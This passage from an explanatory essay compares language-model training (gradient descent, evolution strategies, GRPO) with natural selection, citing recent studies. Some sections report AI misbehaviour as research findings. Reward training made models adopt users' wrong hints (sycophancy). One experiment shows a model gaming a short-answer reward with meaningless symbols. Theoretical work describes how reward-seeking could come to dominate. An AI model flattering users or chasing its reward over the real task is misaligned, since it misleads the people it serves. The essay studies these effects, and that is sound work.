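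Based on the slope for *u*, raising *u* by 0.01 should raise the error by 0.06. If we make the change and run the network, the output is 6.03 and the error is 1.0609, so the prediction is very close. But the training program doesn't need to run the changed network, because it can predict the effect of changing each parameter from a single run of the existing network and one pass backwards.

Unlike following a gradient, selection can act only on variants that already exist. Brown beetles have to exist before birds can overlook them, and a rat has to press the lever before food can reinforce the pressing. Even Whitelam and colleagues' mutation process has to produce each mutant before testing whether it is better.

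Gradient descent is closer to instruction, but it doesn't quite match the old template theory. A template would have supplied the antibody's finished shape, whereas the training text supplies only the desired output. The program calculates the change from that output and the network's current parameters. Two networks with different parameters will therefore change differently when trained on the same text, and a network that already gave B a probability of 1 wouldn't change at all.

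Calculating the gradient requires information about every operation between a parameter and the output, including the slope of each one. Birds have no such information about beetles, and animal trainers have none about a dog's brain. In reward training, the program has this information about the model but not about the scorer. The argument for a third kind of process therefore applies fully to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, but only to the part of reward training that changes the parameters after scoring.

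Someone could object that this view puts too much weight on how the slopes are calculated. The slow method mentioned in the first section, which nudges each parameter in turn, would create and test every variant, but it would give almost the same slopes and therefore almost the same update. It would be odd if replacing backpropagation with this method turned training into natural selection.

The slower method, which nudges each parameter and measures the change in error, isn't selection, because it doesn't choose among the variants it tests. If nudging *u* and nudging *v* both change the error, the program discards both nudged networks and uses the two measurements to calculate a new change to both parameters. A dog breeder, by contrast, measures the dogs and breeds from some of them. Gradient descent therefore differs from selection not only because it runs no trials, but also because it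 combines information about all the parameters into one change.

### Random starting parameters as the variants

A defender of selection could argue that the missing variants are inside the network. Its parameters start at random values, so some parts will happen to be more useful than others before training begins. Perhaps gradient descent mainly strengthens the parts that are already useful, much as an antigen selects antibodies that already fit it.

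The best-known evidence for this comes from Frankle and Carbin's *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019). They trained networks to classify small images, removed the connections whose final weights were closest to zero, reset the rest to their original random values, and trained the smaller network. By repeating this, they found subnetworks with less than 10 to 20 per cent of the original connections that reached about the same accuracy as the full network in a similar number of steps. The same subnetworks learned more slowly and were less accurate when they started from new random values. Frankle and Carbin called the successful subnetworks "winning tickets" because their starting values seemed lucky.

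Frankle and Carbin also conjectured, but did not test, that SGD finds and trains such a subnetwork. Training would then look much like the process Changeux's theory describes, in which there is a surplus of connections and only some prove useful.

The results in "The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" count against the strongest version of this idea. The winning tickets' weights moved further during training than the other weights did, though training should hardly have needed to change them if they were already good solutions. The lucky starting values made a subnetwork easy to train, but gradient descent still had to build the solution. Crick's objection to Edelman applies here too, since the more a structure changes after it has been "selected", the less the selection explains.

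Later work by Frankle and colleagues suggested that the starting values were less decisive. For deeper networks on harder tasks, the method often failed if they reset the connections to their original values, but it worked if they reset them to values from between 0.1 and 7 per cent of the way through training. In those networks, the winning ticket wasn't fully present at the start, and it took some gradient descent to produce it.

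Ramanujan and colleagues found a much better case of selection in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2020). They took a large network with random weights and chose which connections to keep, without ever changing the weights. The resulting subnetwork classified photographs about as accurately as a smaller network trained in the usual way. Everything in the solution existed beforehand, as antibodies do in Jerne's theory.

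The researchers found the subnetwork by giving each connection a score, using gradients to adjust the scores, and keeping the connections that scored highest, rather than by trying out different subnetworks. So a method can choose entirely from existing parts and still use a gradient to make the choice. Ordinary training is further from selection than this method, because it changes the weights and doesn't usually remove any connections.

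Another problem with treating subnetworks as a population is that they overlap. A network with only 20 connections contains more than a million possible subnetworks, and each connection belongs to half of them. Strengthening one connection changes every subnetwork that contains it. Beetles can compete because each has its own body, so a brown beetle can survive while a green one is eaten. Subnetworks aren't separate in this way, and SGD doesn't compare their performance. Random starting values clearly influence what a network learns, but they do so as a starting point for training rather than as a set of competitors.

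### Later batches as the test

The variants might instead be the steps. The gradient from one batch is only an estimate, so each step is in a sense a guess about what will help on the rest of the data. Later batches could be the test, with only the good guesses surviving.

In gradient descent, changes that help on many batches accumulate, while changes that reflect the accidents of particular batches mostly cancel out. Suppose every batch pushes one parameter up by 1 and pushes another up or down by 1 at random. With a learning rate of 0.01, after 100 steps the first parameter will have moved by 1 and the second typically by only about 0.1.

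But averaging is enough to explain this. A surveyor who measures a field 100 times and takes the mean also keeps what the measurements have in common and removes most of the random error, without selecting some measurements over others.

Another difference is that SGD keeps every step, whereas testing a guess requires comparing its result with what would have happened otherwise, or at least being able to reject it. Whitelam and colleagues' mutation process meets this requirement. If an unusual batch moves *w* from 2 to 2.3, SGD calculates the slope at 2.3 and takes another step. Plain SGD would take the same step if *w* had started at 2.3 or an engineer had typed the number in, so the step corrects *w* from its current value without evaluating the change that produced that value.

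## How much a score tells the learner, and how much a gradient tells it

With small enough mutations, evolution can, on average, move a network in the same direction as backpropagation, but it may need very many trials to find that direction. Researchers have now trained the same language models with and without gradients, so we can compare the results.

### From scores alone to a full gradient

Training methods differ in how much the program can calculate and how much it has to find out by trial.

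| Method | Slopes the program can calculate | What it must find out by trial |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategy | None | How changes to the parameters affect the score |
| Policy gradient, such as GRPO | How each parameter affects an answer's probability | Which answers score well |
| Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning | How each parameter affects the loss | Nothing |

An evolution strategy works in rounds. The program makes copies of a network, adds a small random number to every parameter of each copy, and scores the copies. It then discards them and updates the original:

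change in parameters = learning rate × average of (normalised score × perturbation)

A copy's perturbation is its list of random numbers. The copy's normalised score is how many standard deviations its score is above or below the average. The network therefore moves towards perturbations that scored above average and away from those that scored below it.

Because normalised scores average zero, the formula's average of score times perturbation is the covariance of the two, which is the selection term in the Price equation. So, unlike ordinary training, an evolution strategy has a population whose members contribute unequally to the next generation. The inheritance is unusual, though, because every new copy descends from the same blend of all the old ones.

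In the one-parameter network at *w* = 1, copies at 0.9 and 1.1 have errors of 3.025 and 2.025. The error falls by 1 as *w* rises by 0.2, so the slope is −5, the same value calculus gives.

### The cost of a random direction

Two runs are enough to estimate the gradient for one parameter. In a network with billions of parameters, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the gradient.

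In a space of *d* parameters, we can choose *d* directions at right angles to one another. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of the gradient's components along them add up to its squared length. If we choose the directions at random, each has the same expected share, so a random direction captures 1/*d* of the squared length on average. If the gradient is (3, 4), its squared length is 25 and a random direction captures 12.5 on average. With 4 billion parameters, the share is one four-billionth. A short move along a random direction then typically changes the loss by about 1/63,000 (the square root of that share) as much as a move of the same length straight down the slope.

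Averaging over many directions recovers the gradient, but slowly. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023) analyzed a method that measures the slope along *n* random directions in a model with *d* parameters. Its estimate of the gradient is correct on average, but the expected squared length is (*d* + *n* − 1)/*n* times the gradient's, and the excess is sideways movement. To be sure that this movement doesn't raise the loss, an engineer has to cut the learning rate to *n*/(*d* + *n* − 1) of SGD's. With 30 directions and 4 billion parameters, that is about 1/133,000,000 of SGD's rate. On this reasoning, blind search in a large language model should make almost no progress.

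### Fine-tuning without backpropagation

Salimans and colleagues revived evolution strategies for deep networks in 2017. According to *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025), the 2017 method did about as well as reinforcement learning in games and simulated control tasks but needed more samples. That paper gives the population size as 10,000, while *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) gives a maximum of 1,440. Work of this kind had dealt with networks of at most a few million parameters.

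Malladi and colleagues tried blind search on far larger models, using a method called MeZO. At each step, MeZO picks a random direction and runs the network twice, once with the parameters shifted slightly forwards along it and once backwards. It then updates the parameters along that direction in proportion to the difference in loss. They fine-tuned OPT-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples from each of 11 language tasks. On seven of the tasks, the best version of MeZO beat ordinary fine-tuning or came within a percentage point of it, using a twelfth of the memory. MeZO took 20,000 steps, compared with 625 for ordinary fine-tuning.

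The loss MeZO used in these runs reflects how probable the model found the right answer, not just whether it answered correctly. When the researchers trained a smaller model using only its accuracy as the score, its result fell only slightly on a sentiment task, from 93.3 to 92.7 per cent, but dropped from 94.3 to 68.6 per cent on a task of sorting questions by topic. So the detail in a score can matter a good deal even when the program never calculates a gradient.

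### Why blind search can succeed

Sideways movement does no harm in a direction where the loss is flat, though the pessimistic calculation assumes it does. Malladi and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the slowdown depends on the "effective rank" of the loss surface instead of the number of parameters. The effective rank is the total curvature over all directions divided by the curvature in the most sharply curved one. If the loss curves equally in 100 directions and is flat in billions of others, the effective rank is 100, and MeZO needs roughly 100 times as many steps as SGD.

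Measuring the effective rank of a large language model would take too much computation, so they relied on indirect evidence. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) had shown that adjusting a small set of numbers can work as well as adjusting every parameter of a pretrained model. *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2026) likewise traces most of the improvement in fine-tuning to a few sharply curved directions.

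Pretraining seems to create these favourable conditions. MeZO worked only when the researchers phrased each task as a prompt, which made it resemble the text prediction the model had already learned. Even then, MeZO is slow because of the high dimension, according to Behric, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *ConMeZO*. They made it up to twice as fast by drawing directions from a cone around its recent movement.

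Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, improved a pretrained model without repeated steps. They made 5,000 randomly perturbed copies of it, tested them on a small training set, kept the best 50 and had those vote on each answer. With equal computing power for training, this mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and an evolution strategy on models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Because 50 copies vote, each answer takes 50 times as much computing, and part of the gain came from better-formatted answers.

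This is more plainly selection than an evolution strategy is, since the variants exist before the test and the survivors stay unchanged. It is also a single round, with no reproduction. Guess and check from random starting parameters became impractical with a few dozen images, so guessing works here because of the pretrained starting point. Gan and Isola found that the share of perturbations that improve a model rises steadily with the model's size. In a small demonstration, they perturbed networks that predict the next point on a curve. Perturbing an untrained network barely changed its predictions, but perturbing one trained on several types of curve produced many different continuations, some close to the right one.

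Pretraining is much harder to do without gradients. Sarkar and colleagues developed EGGROLL, an evolution strategy whose perturbations take so little compute that it can test very large numbers of them, and used it to train a small language model from scratch. A population of two did badly. A population of 1,048,576 reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte of text, against 3.58 for a network trained by backpropagation on batches of the same size, but it used about 180 times as many GPU-hours. The two networks also had different architectures, so the lower loss doesn't show that EGGROLL is the better optimiser.

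### Evolution strategies against GRPO

Qiu and colleagues used an evolution strategy with a population of only 30 to train every parameter of seven open Qwen and Llama models, which ranged from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The task, Countdown, is to make a target number from given numbers by arithmetic, such as 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. On average, the evolution strategy raised accuracy by 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and about 21 for GRPO. The researchers tuned PPO and GRPO separately for each model but used the same settings for all the evolution runs.

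Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison with the same evolution code and a different implementation of GRPO. GRPO came out ahead in seven of eight pairings of model and task. Two models appear in both studies, with these accuracies on Countdown:

| Model | Evolution strategy, 2025 | GRPO, 2025 | Evolution strategy, 2026 | GRPO, 2026 |
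|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 37.3% | 14.8% | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.8% | 14.5% | 15.2% | 37.6% |

GRPO's accuracy more than doubled in both cases. For the Llama model, the evolution strategy did about the same as before, so the reversal there is almost entirely due to GRPO's improvement. A weak GRPO baseline therefore probably explains much of the evolution strategy's large advantage in the first study.

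Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found that the methods scored similarly on a newer model, Qwen3-4B. After 100 rounds, the evolution strategy was ahead on three of their four tasks and 6.8 points behind on the fourth, a set of chemistry questions. After 300 rounds, it was ahead on all four, by 1.5 to 5.2 points.

Hardware can also affect which method does better. On a single GPU, Sarkar and colleagues could generate 1,024 answers at a time with EGGROLL but only 64 with GRPO, which needs memory for its gradients. After the same amount of training time, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 35 per cent on Countdown with EGGROLL and 23 per cent with GRPO. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, have since halved the number of evaluations per direction, which improved results in 11 of 14 tests on models of up to 14 billion parameters. On present evidence,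 neither approach is reliably more accurate for fine-tuning by reward.

### One bit per answer

A score also limits how much a model can learn from each attempt. In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman estimates that marking an answer right or wrong gives the model at most about one bit of information, as much as the result of a fair coin toss.

In a policy gradient update, the advantage multiplies a direction that depends only on the model and the sampled answer. Any information in the update about which answers deserve reward must therefore come from the advantage. If the advantage has two possible values, it carries at most one bit per answer. Supervised training typically supplies about one bit per token, so for answers thousands of tokens long, reward supplies roughly a thousand times less information per token.

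Schulman used the estimate to predict that training a small number of parameters would be enough. One run on mathematics problems sampled 32 answers to each of about 10,000 problems, which gives at most 320,000 bits at one bit per answer. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's parameters and trains a small number of extra ones. The smallest version for an 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million, which should be ample for 320,000 bits, and it did learn as well as full training. The result doesn't precisely confirm the estimate, since it would also follow if good solutions required changing the model's parameters in only a few directions.

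The same reasoning applies to blind search. Malladi and colleagues point out that one can rebuild a 66-billion-parameter model trained with MeZO from the original model, a random seed and one two-byte number for each of 20,000 steps. Those numbers also come to 320,000 bits. In Hoy and colleagues' experiments, each of 30 copies answered 200 questions in every round. If each answer was simply right or wrong, a copy's total had 201 possible values and carried at most 7.7 bits. For all 30 copies over 100 rounds, that makes at most about 23,000 bits, or less than three kilobytes, yet accuracy on Countdown rose from 20.5 to 75.1 per cent. GRPO could have drawn up to 200 bits from the same 200 answers, because it uses each score separately.

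One bit is an upper limit, and the real amount depends on how often the model succeeds. In *bits per sample*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares the surprise of seeing the right answer, −log₂ *p*, with the average information in a mark of right or wrong:

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model answers correctly. For answer B in the three-answer example, with *p* = 0.3, the text supplies 1.74 bits and a score supplies 0.88. At *p* = 0.001, the text supplies 9.97 bits and a score supplies 0.011. The slopes for rare answers in pretraining and reinforcement learning differ in the same way. This is why developers need a model that sometimes succeeds before they can train it by reward.

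At *p* = 0.9, however, the formulas give 0.15 bits for the text and 0.47 for the score. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first measures the surprise only when the likely answer proves right, while the second averages over both outcomes. On average, a score can't give the learner more information than the right answer, because anyone who knows the right answer can work out the score. If there are only two possible answers and the model's probabilities are accurate, seeing the right answer also provides 0.47 bits on average.

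Estimates of how much information pretraining stores are even rougher. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, divides the storage in GPT-4's parameters by its training tokens and gets about 3 bits per token. That estimate counts about 30 bits per parameter, but Thinking Machines cites a finding that networks store only about 2, which would lower the result to 0.2 bits per token.

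The one-bit limit applies to training that gives each whole answer a single pass-or-fail score. A scorer that marks each step of an answer can supply more information, and so can training the model to predict the results of its actions, as Tolman's rats learned which place follows which.

Another objection is that bits differ in usefulness. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that most of what a model learns from predicting text has little to do with any particular task, whereas a reward is entirely about success at that task. This would help explain why reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps.

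The argument is plausible, but part of the evidence is weak. The essay notes that supervised training on a model's own successful answers works less well than reinforcement learning, even though it has a loss for every token. But the model wrote those tokens itself, so the only new information is that the answer succeeded, which is still one bit. The comparison is therefore between two uses of the same sparse feedback, and the supervised one ignores failures.

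### Differences between the trained models

Two models can score equally well on a task and still differ in other ways. Hoy and colleagues measured how far an evolution strategy and GRPO each moved the parameters of Qwen3-4B as it learned four tasks in turn. After the first task, the evolution strategy had moved them a total distance of 87.3, and GRPO had moved them 1.0. GRPO left about 88 per cent of the parameters almost unchanged, compared with under 4 per cent for the evolution strategy. The two directions of movement were nearly at right angles.

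Almost all of the evolution strategy's extra movement was random. On a flat surface, scores say nothing about which perturbations are better, so the network wanders, and its expected squared distance from the start is:

(learning rate)² × rounds × parameters ÷ population size

With a learning rate of 0.00075, 100 rounds, 4 billion parameters and a population of 30, the distance should be about 86.6. After four tasks, or 400 rounds, it should be 173.2, and Hoy and colleagues measured 173.0. This drift resembles genetic drift, which is also weaker in larger populations. Gradient descent has no such drift, since a parameter with zero slope doesn't move.

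Most of the wandering did little harm to the tasks being trained. When the researchers mixed the parameters of the two trained models in various proportions, accuracy stayed close to that of the separate models or rose above it. But the wandering affected other abilities. Over the four tasks, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 3.7 points with the evolution strategy and rose by 0.8 with GRPO. The score on a test of following instructions rose by 2.2 points with the evolution strategy and fell by 1.3 with GRPO. Training on one task with the evolution strategy also tended to change the model's answers on other tasks more than training with GRPO did, though the size of this effect varied widely between runs.

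Abdi and colleagues saw clearer forgetting. As they trained a model on Countdown with an evolution strategy, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, dropped by about 10 per cent from its peak. It went on falling after progress on Countdown had almost stopped. A model trained with GRPO kept its earlier accuracy.

If random drift causes the forgetting, the forgetting reflects a difference in efficiency more than a difference in kind. According to the formula, a population 100 times as large would cut the distance to a tenth, and stopping earlier would also help. Hoy and colleagues found that models forgot much less after 100 rounds per task than after 300. But when computing power is limited, an inefficient method can still produce a different model.

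Another reported difference might remain even with a larger population. Qiu and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for short answers, whether or not they were correct. With little or no penalty for drifting from the original model, models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. Models trained with the evolution strategy never did, even though they had no such penalty. The researchers suggest that an evolution strategy favours parameter settings whose close neighbours also score well, so a trick that works only at one precise setting gains little.

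This is plausible because an evolution strategy follows the slope of the average score in a region, and a larger population estimates that average better without making the region smaller. Sarkar and colleagues proved that the difference between this slope and the ordinary gradient vanishes in very large networks if the perturbations are small enough, but that larger perturbations can preserve it. If the explanation is right, the size of the perturbations could affect what a model learns as well as how quickly. The evidence for this so far comes from one model on one task, with four runs per setting.

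## Whether reinforcement learning selects existing behaviour or builds new behaviour

The question of whether training selects or builds behaviour arises mainly for reinforcement learning. Unlike an evolution strategy, GRPO has no population of networks, but the answers it samples might be a population that reward acts on. If reward only changes how often a model gives answers it could already give, the model's abilities before reward training limit what it can do afterwards. Reward training also builds behaviour if it leads to answers that the model would practically never have given before.

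### Traits that spread without a reward of their own

In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Adil Soubki, Elizabeth Tan and Miles Cranmer treat each prompt-answer pair as a member of a population. A trait is any measurable property of a pair, and its level is the average over the answers the model would give. Because training doesn't alter the text of an answer, the Price equation's transmission term is zero for traits visible in the text, which leaves only the covariance between fitness and trait.

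In the three-answer example, suppose B and C are polite and A is rude, but the scorer only checks whether the answer is B. The average reward-training step described earlier changes the probabilities of A, B and C from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to about 0.435, 0.374 and 0.190. The probability of a polite answer rises from 50 to about 56 per cent because B, the rewarded answer, happens to be polite. The scorer does not reward politeness itself, and C becomes less likely despite being polite.

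Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking. They compare it to the work of the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev, who began breeding silver foxes in 1959 and selected them only for tameness. Within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats.

Their first test on a language model was about sycophancy, which here means adopting a user's wrong suggestion. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on arithmetic questions with four options, and rewarded correct answers regardless of any suggestion. Some runs had no suggestions. In the others, each prompt mentioned that another person had suggested one of the options, and the suggestion was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the run. Each run had 100 updates, each using 16 new questions and eight answers per question.

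The researchers measured sycophancy by asking 512 questions with two different wrong hints and checking how much more often a model chose a wrong option when the hint suggested it. Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time came to follow almost every wrong hint. By the end of training, changing the hint had almost no effect on the other models. The change in sycophancy calculated from the Price equation, averaged over three runs, was always within 0.033 of the measured change, on a scale where 1 means the model always follows the hint.

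These results make sense if we compare following the hint with guessing. A guess among four options is right 25 per cent of the time, so a model that is bad at arithmetic gains by following hints that are right half the time, but not by following hints that are right 25 per cent of the time.

This also makes hint-following different from the foxes' floppy ears. Following a fairly reliable hint produces right answers, whereas floppy ears don't make a fox tame. In Sober's terms, training selected *for* hint-following, but Belyaev's breeding was only selection *of* floppy ears. Soubki and colleagues' definition covers both cases, because it requires only that the reward doesn't explicitly target the trait. A developer would want to tell them apart, because making hints less reliable removes the benefit of following them, but a trait that merely accompanies success has no benefit to remove. Soubki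 and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for the unwanted trait from the reward, which could work in either case if someone has noticed the trait and can measure it.

The other language-model test measured internal activity. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-2B-Base on school maths problems and tracked its activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into separate features. They chose 15 of the 32,768 features: the five that correlated most positively with reward before training, the five that correlated most negatively, and five with almost no correlation. Over 20 training steps, the first five generally became more active, the next five less active, and the neutral ones stayed close to their original levels. The calculated changes from one step to the next correlated with the measured changes at 0.98.

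The features mostly stopped changing after three to five steps, but the model's accuracy kept rising, so the cause of the later improvement didn't show up in these features.

The design also excluded one way an internal trait can change. The researchers measured the features at the model's twelfth layer and trained only the layers after it, so any given text always produced the same activity there and the transmission term stayed at zero. In ordinary training every layer can change, and a model may come to process the same text differently. That change would be part of the transmission term, so the term is an obvious place to look for newly built mechanisms.

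### Accounting for a change and forecasting one

Because the Price equation is an identity, the close agreement in both tests shows only that the researchers could estimate the covariance well from a limited number of sampled answers. To calculate the covariance, they needed each answer's probability before and after the training step, so they had to carry out the step first. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way of accounting for changes, not forecasting them.

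A forecast needs a rule that gives the next change from the present state. *Beam Model Technical Report* offers one, which its developers based on population genetics. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), each batch of GRPO changes the log-weight of a behaviour, which works like the adjustable score of an answer, by:

constant × share of answers with the behaviour × their average advantage

The developers estimated the constant from a single run, then used the formula to predict how much each component of the reward would rise in 318 runs. The predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains and were better than a forecast based only on pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. The model's behaviour before reward training helped predict its later behaviour, but some behaviours became much more or less common.

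This was a real forecast, unlike the Price calculation, but it concerned things that the reward targeted. To forecast a hitchhiker, a developer would first have to know its average advantage.

*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) examined eight models and seven training algorithms. The part of the parameter change that lay along a single dominant direction accounted for more than 99 per cent of the gain in reasoning, and it grew along a nearly straight line. Extrapolating from the early part of a run made training up to 2.5 times as fast and kept more than 96 per cent of the reasoning performance. Such steady movement makes a late discovery that turns training in a new direction unlikely. It doesn't rule out new behaviour, though, since a network's outputs can change abruptly while its parameters change smoothly.

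### Varied tasks and strategies that work everywhere

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, meant to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Developers could then address the causes of a bad trait and not just its symptoms. The researchers tested the framework on several kinds of reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, will favour strategies that work across many environments. Reward-seeking, which means choosing actions because they are likely to score highly, would be one such strategy.

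The Beam formula shows how this could happen. Suppose a model trains in several environments. In each, 30 per cent of its answers use a trick that works only there, and 1 per cent use a general strategy that works everywhere. Both have the same advantage. Each batch adds 30 times as much to the local trick's log-weight as to the general strategy's, but a trick gains only from batches in its own environment, while the general strategy gains from every batch. If we divide a fixed number of batches evenly among 10 environments, each trick initially gains three times as much as the general strategy. With 30 environments they gain equally, and with 100 the general strategy gains more than three times as much as each trick.

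In this calculation, a strategy that starts ten times rarer needs ten times as many environments to keep up. *Physics of RL*, a forum post about a toy model of reward-seeking, describes a similar trade-off. Enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first. When initial rarity and training variety are both plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary where reward-seeking becomes dominant is roughly a straight line.

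A commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that the argument works only if rewarding a strategy in one environment makes it more common in the others, which depends on the parameters that different prompts share. The commenter also noted that some strategies may improve faster than others. A model that reasons explicitly about its reward might do badly at first but find better ways of earning it, so its early performance would be a poor guide to its later performance.

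### Where GRPO departs from the replicator equation

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, compare GRPO to natural selection. They sort the possible answers to a prompt into types and work out how the probability of each type changes. They focus on unreliable scorers, such as software tests that pass some faulty programs.

One study found that the direction of learning depends on the share of right answers that the scorer accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If the scorer accepts 80 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones, the difference is 0.5, so right answers should still take over, but more slowly than with a perfect scorer. If it accepts 40 per cent of right answers and 60 per cent of wrong ones, the difference is −0.2, and wrong answers should take over. In experiments on Python programming with a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose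 when the difference was positive and fell when it was negative. Similarly, birds that sometimes eat brown beetles by mistake would still make the beetle population browner, as long as they caught green ones more often.

The likeness to selection is not exact, however. In the replicator equation, types with the same fitness grow or shrink by the same proportion. A and C both earn a reward of 0, so A should remain 2.5 times as common as C, however much B gains. But an expected policy-gradient step with a learning rate of 1 changes the scores of A, B and C by −0.15, +0.21 and −0.06. A, the more common wrong answer, therefore loses a larger proportion of its share than C does, and the ratio of A to C falls to about 2.28.

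This happens because a policy gradient changes each answer's score by its probability times its advantage. For A, that is 0.5 × (−0.3) = −0.15, and for C it is 0.2 × (−0.3) = −0.06. A common type of beetle leaves more offspring in total because it has more parents, but each parent is no more fertile. In a policy gradient, being common also increases the proportional change in an answer's probability.

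The extra factor matters most for rare answers. If one answer in 1,000 is right, the share of right answers grows about 1,000 times more slowly in Rad and colleagues' equation than in a replicator equation with the same advantages and learning rate.

We can remove this factor by using the natural gradient. An ordinary gradient step measures its length by how far the parameters move, while the natural gradient measures it by how much the output probabilities change. With a separate score for each answer, this amounts to dividing each score's slope by the answer's probability:

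A: −0.15 ÷ 0.5 = −0.3

B: 0.21 ÷ 0.3 = 0.7

C: −0.06 ÷ 0.2 = −0.3

A and C now lose the same proportion. The new probabilities are about 0.330, 0.538 and 0.132, and the ratio of A to C is still 2.5. A replicator step gives exactly these probabilities if A and C have a fitness of 1 and B has a fitness of *e*, about 2.72. In terms of Frank's law, the two kinds of step have the same force and differ only in the metric.

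This exact match holds only for an idealised form of training. Developers generally use optimisers such as AdamW, which don't rescale the update in this way, and a real network has no separate score for each complete answer. So when researchers describe GRPO as replicator dynamics, we need to check which metric they assumed.

### Why answers become less varied

Selection tends to use up the variation it acts on, and reward training often makes a model's answers less varied too. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning–Creativity Trade-off*, review evidence of this effect of reward training in mathematics, storytelling and idea generation. One study they cite found that supervised fine-tuning preserved variety, but the training on human feedback that followed notably reduced it.

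Some loss of variety is unavoidable, since a model that stops giving wrong answers gives fewer different answers. The loss is more puzzling when several answers are right. Suppose answers B and C are both correct and B starts out 1.5 times as common as C. Rad and colleagues predict that the correct answer with the highest initial probability, here B, will eventually replace the other correct answers. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar predict that GRPO will, on average, leave the ratio at 1.5.

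The two papers disagree because they use different metrics. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar use the Shahshahani metric, which corresponds to the natural gradient, so the ratio between equally good answers stays the same as they grow. With the ordinary gradient, B gains proportionally more than C only because it is more common. If the steps are small and follow the average update, B will be about 4.8 times as common as C by the time the wrong answer A has fallen to 1 per cent. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes this kind of process as rich-get-richer dynamics, in which the starting model strongly influences the result.

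Even with the Shahshahani metric, the two answers may not both survive. GRPO estimates each update from a small group of samples, and one group may by chance include five Bs and no Cs. Nothing pulls the ratio back to 1.5 afterwards, so it wanders until one answer has nearly disappeared. This is the same process as genetic drift between two equally fit types, and it is faster with smaller batches. Variety therefore shrinks under both accounts, but they differ on whether we could predict from the starting model which answer will dominate.

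Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar calculate that other training methods behave differently. If developers repeatedly train a model on its own correct answers, the more common answer displaces the rarer ones, even with the Shahshahani metric. Direct Preference Optimization tends to make the preferred answers equally common. The researchers propose adding a bonus for variety and a penalty for answers that resemble one another, and they prove that, under certain assumptions, this leads to a single stable mixture of answers. The bonus gives rare answers an advantage, much as birds that look for the most common colour of beetle give the other colours an advantage.

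### An experiment with two strategies

To tell selection from construction, an experimenter needs to know which strategies a model had before reward training. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled this by first teaching a model the strategies. Their problems used arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10, wrapping around after 10, with arbitrary symbols in place of the numbers so that the model couldn't easily rely on mathematics it already knew.

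Some problems gave a starting number and a list of operations, and asked for the result. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number. The model could work forwards through the operations or backwards from the end. Either method could solve either type of problem, but working forwards was easier for finding a result, and working backwards for finding a starting number.

The researchers fine-tuned copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on examples of forward reasoning, backward reasoning or an even mixture of both. The problems in these examples had two to five operations. They then trained each copy with GRPO on problems with six to nine operations, rewarding only the final answer.

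| Strategies in the examples | Accuracy on short problems before reward training | Accuracy on long problems after reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | About 80% | About 60% |
| Backward only | About 80% | About 50% |
| Both | About 80% | At least 95% |

The copy that had learned both strategies began by choosing between them at random. Reward training taught it to match the strategy to the problem, and this was the main reason it improved. The copies with one strategy continued to do badly on problems that didn't suit it. Using the other strategy would have earned them more reward, but the researchers saw no new reasoning pattern in any copy. However, the training also penalised drifting from the starting model, which would have made new patterns harder to find.

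In another test, 90 per cent of the problems suited forward reasoning, and about 90 per cent of the model's answers came to use it. The model was using each strategy where it worked, so that share reflected the mix of problems and does not show that reward training favours forward reasoning in general.

This is strong evidence that reward training can work by selection, but the model also gained a new ability to choose the right one of its two existing strategies, and it used this ability on problems that were not in its training set. Changing only the shares of answers to the training prompts would not have changed its answers to new prompts. The network must have learned to connect features of a problem with a strategy, which is the associative part of learning in Sutton and Barto's classification.

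Krishnamurthy and colleagues also found that the model became better at carrying out the right strategy once it had chosen it. This improvement contributed less to the gain, and it depended on training with harder problems than those in the examples. When the training problems were no harder than the examples, reward training did not improve the model's performance on more difficult problems.

### Problems the starting model can't solve

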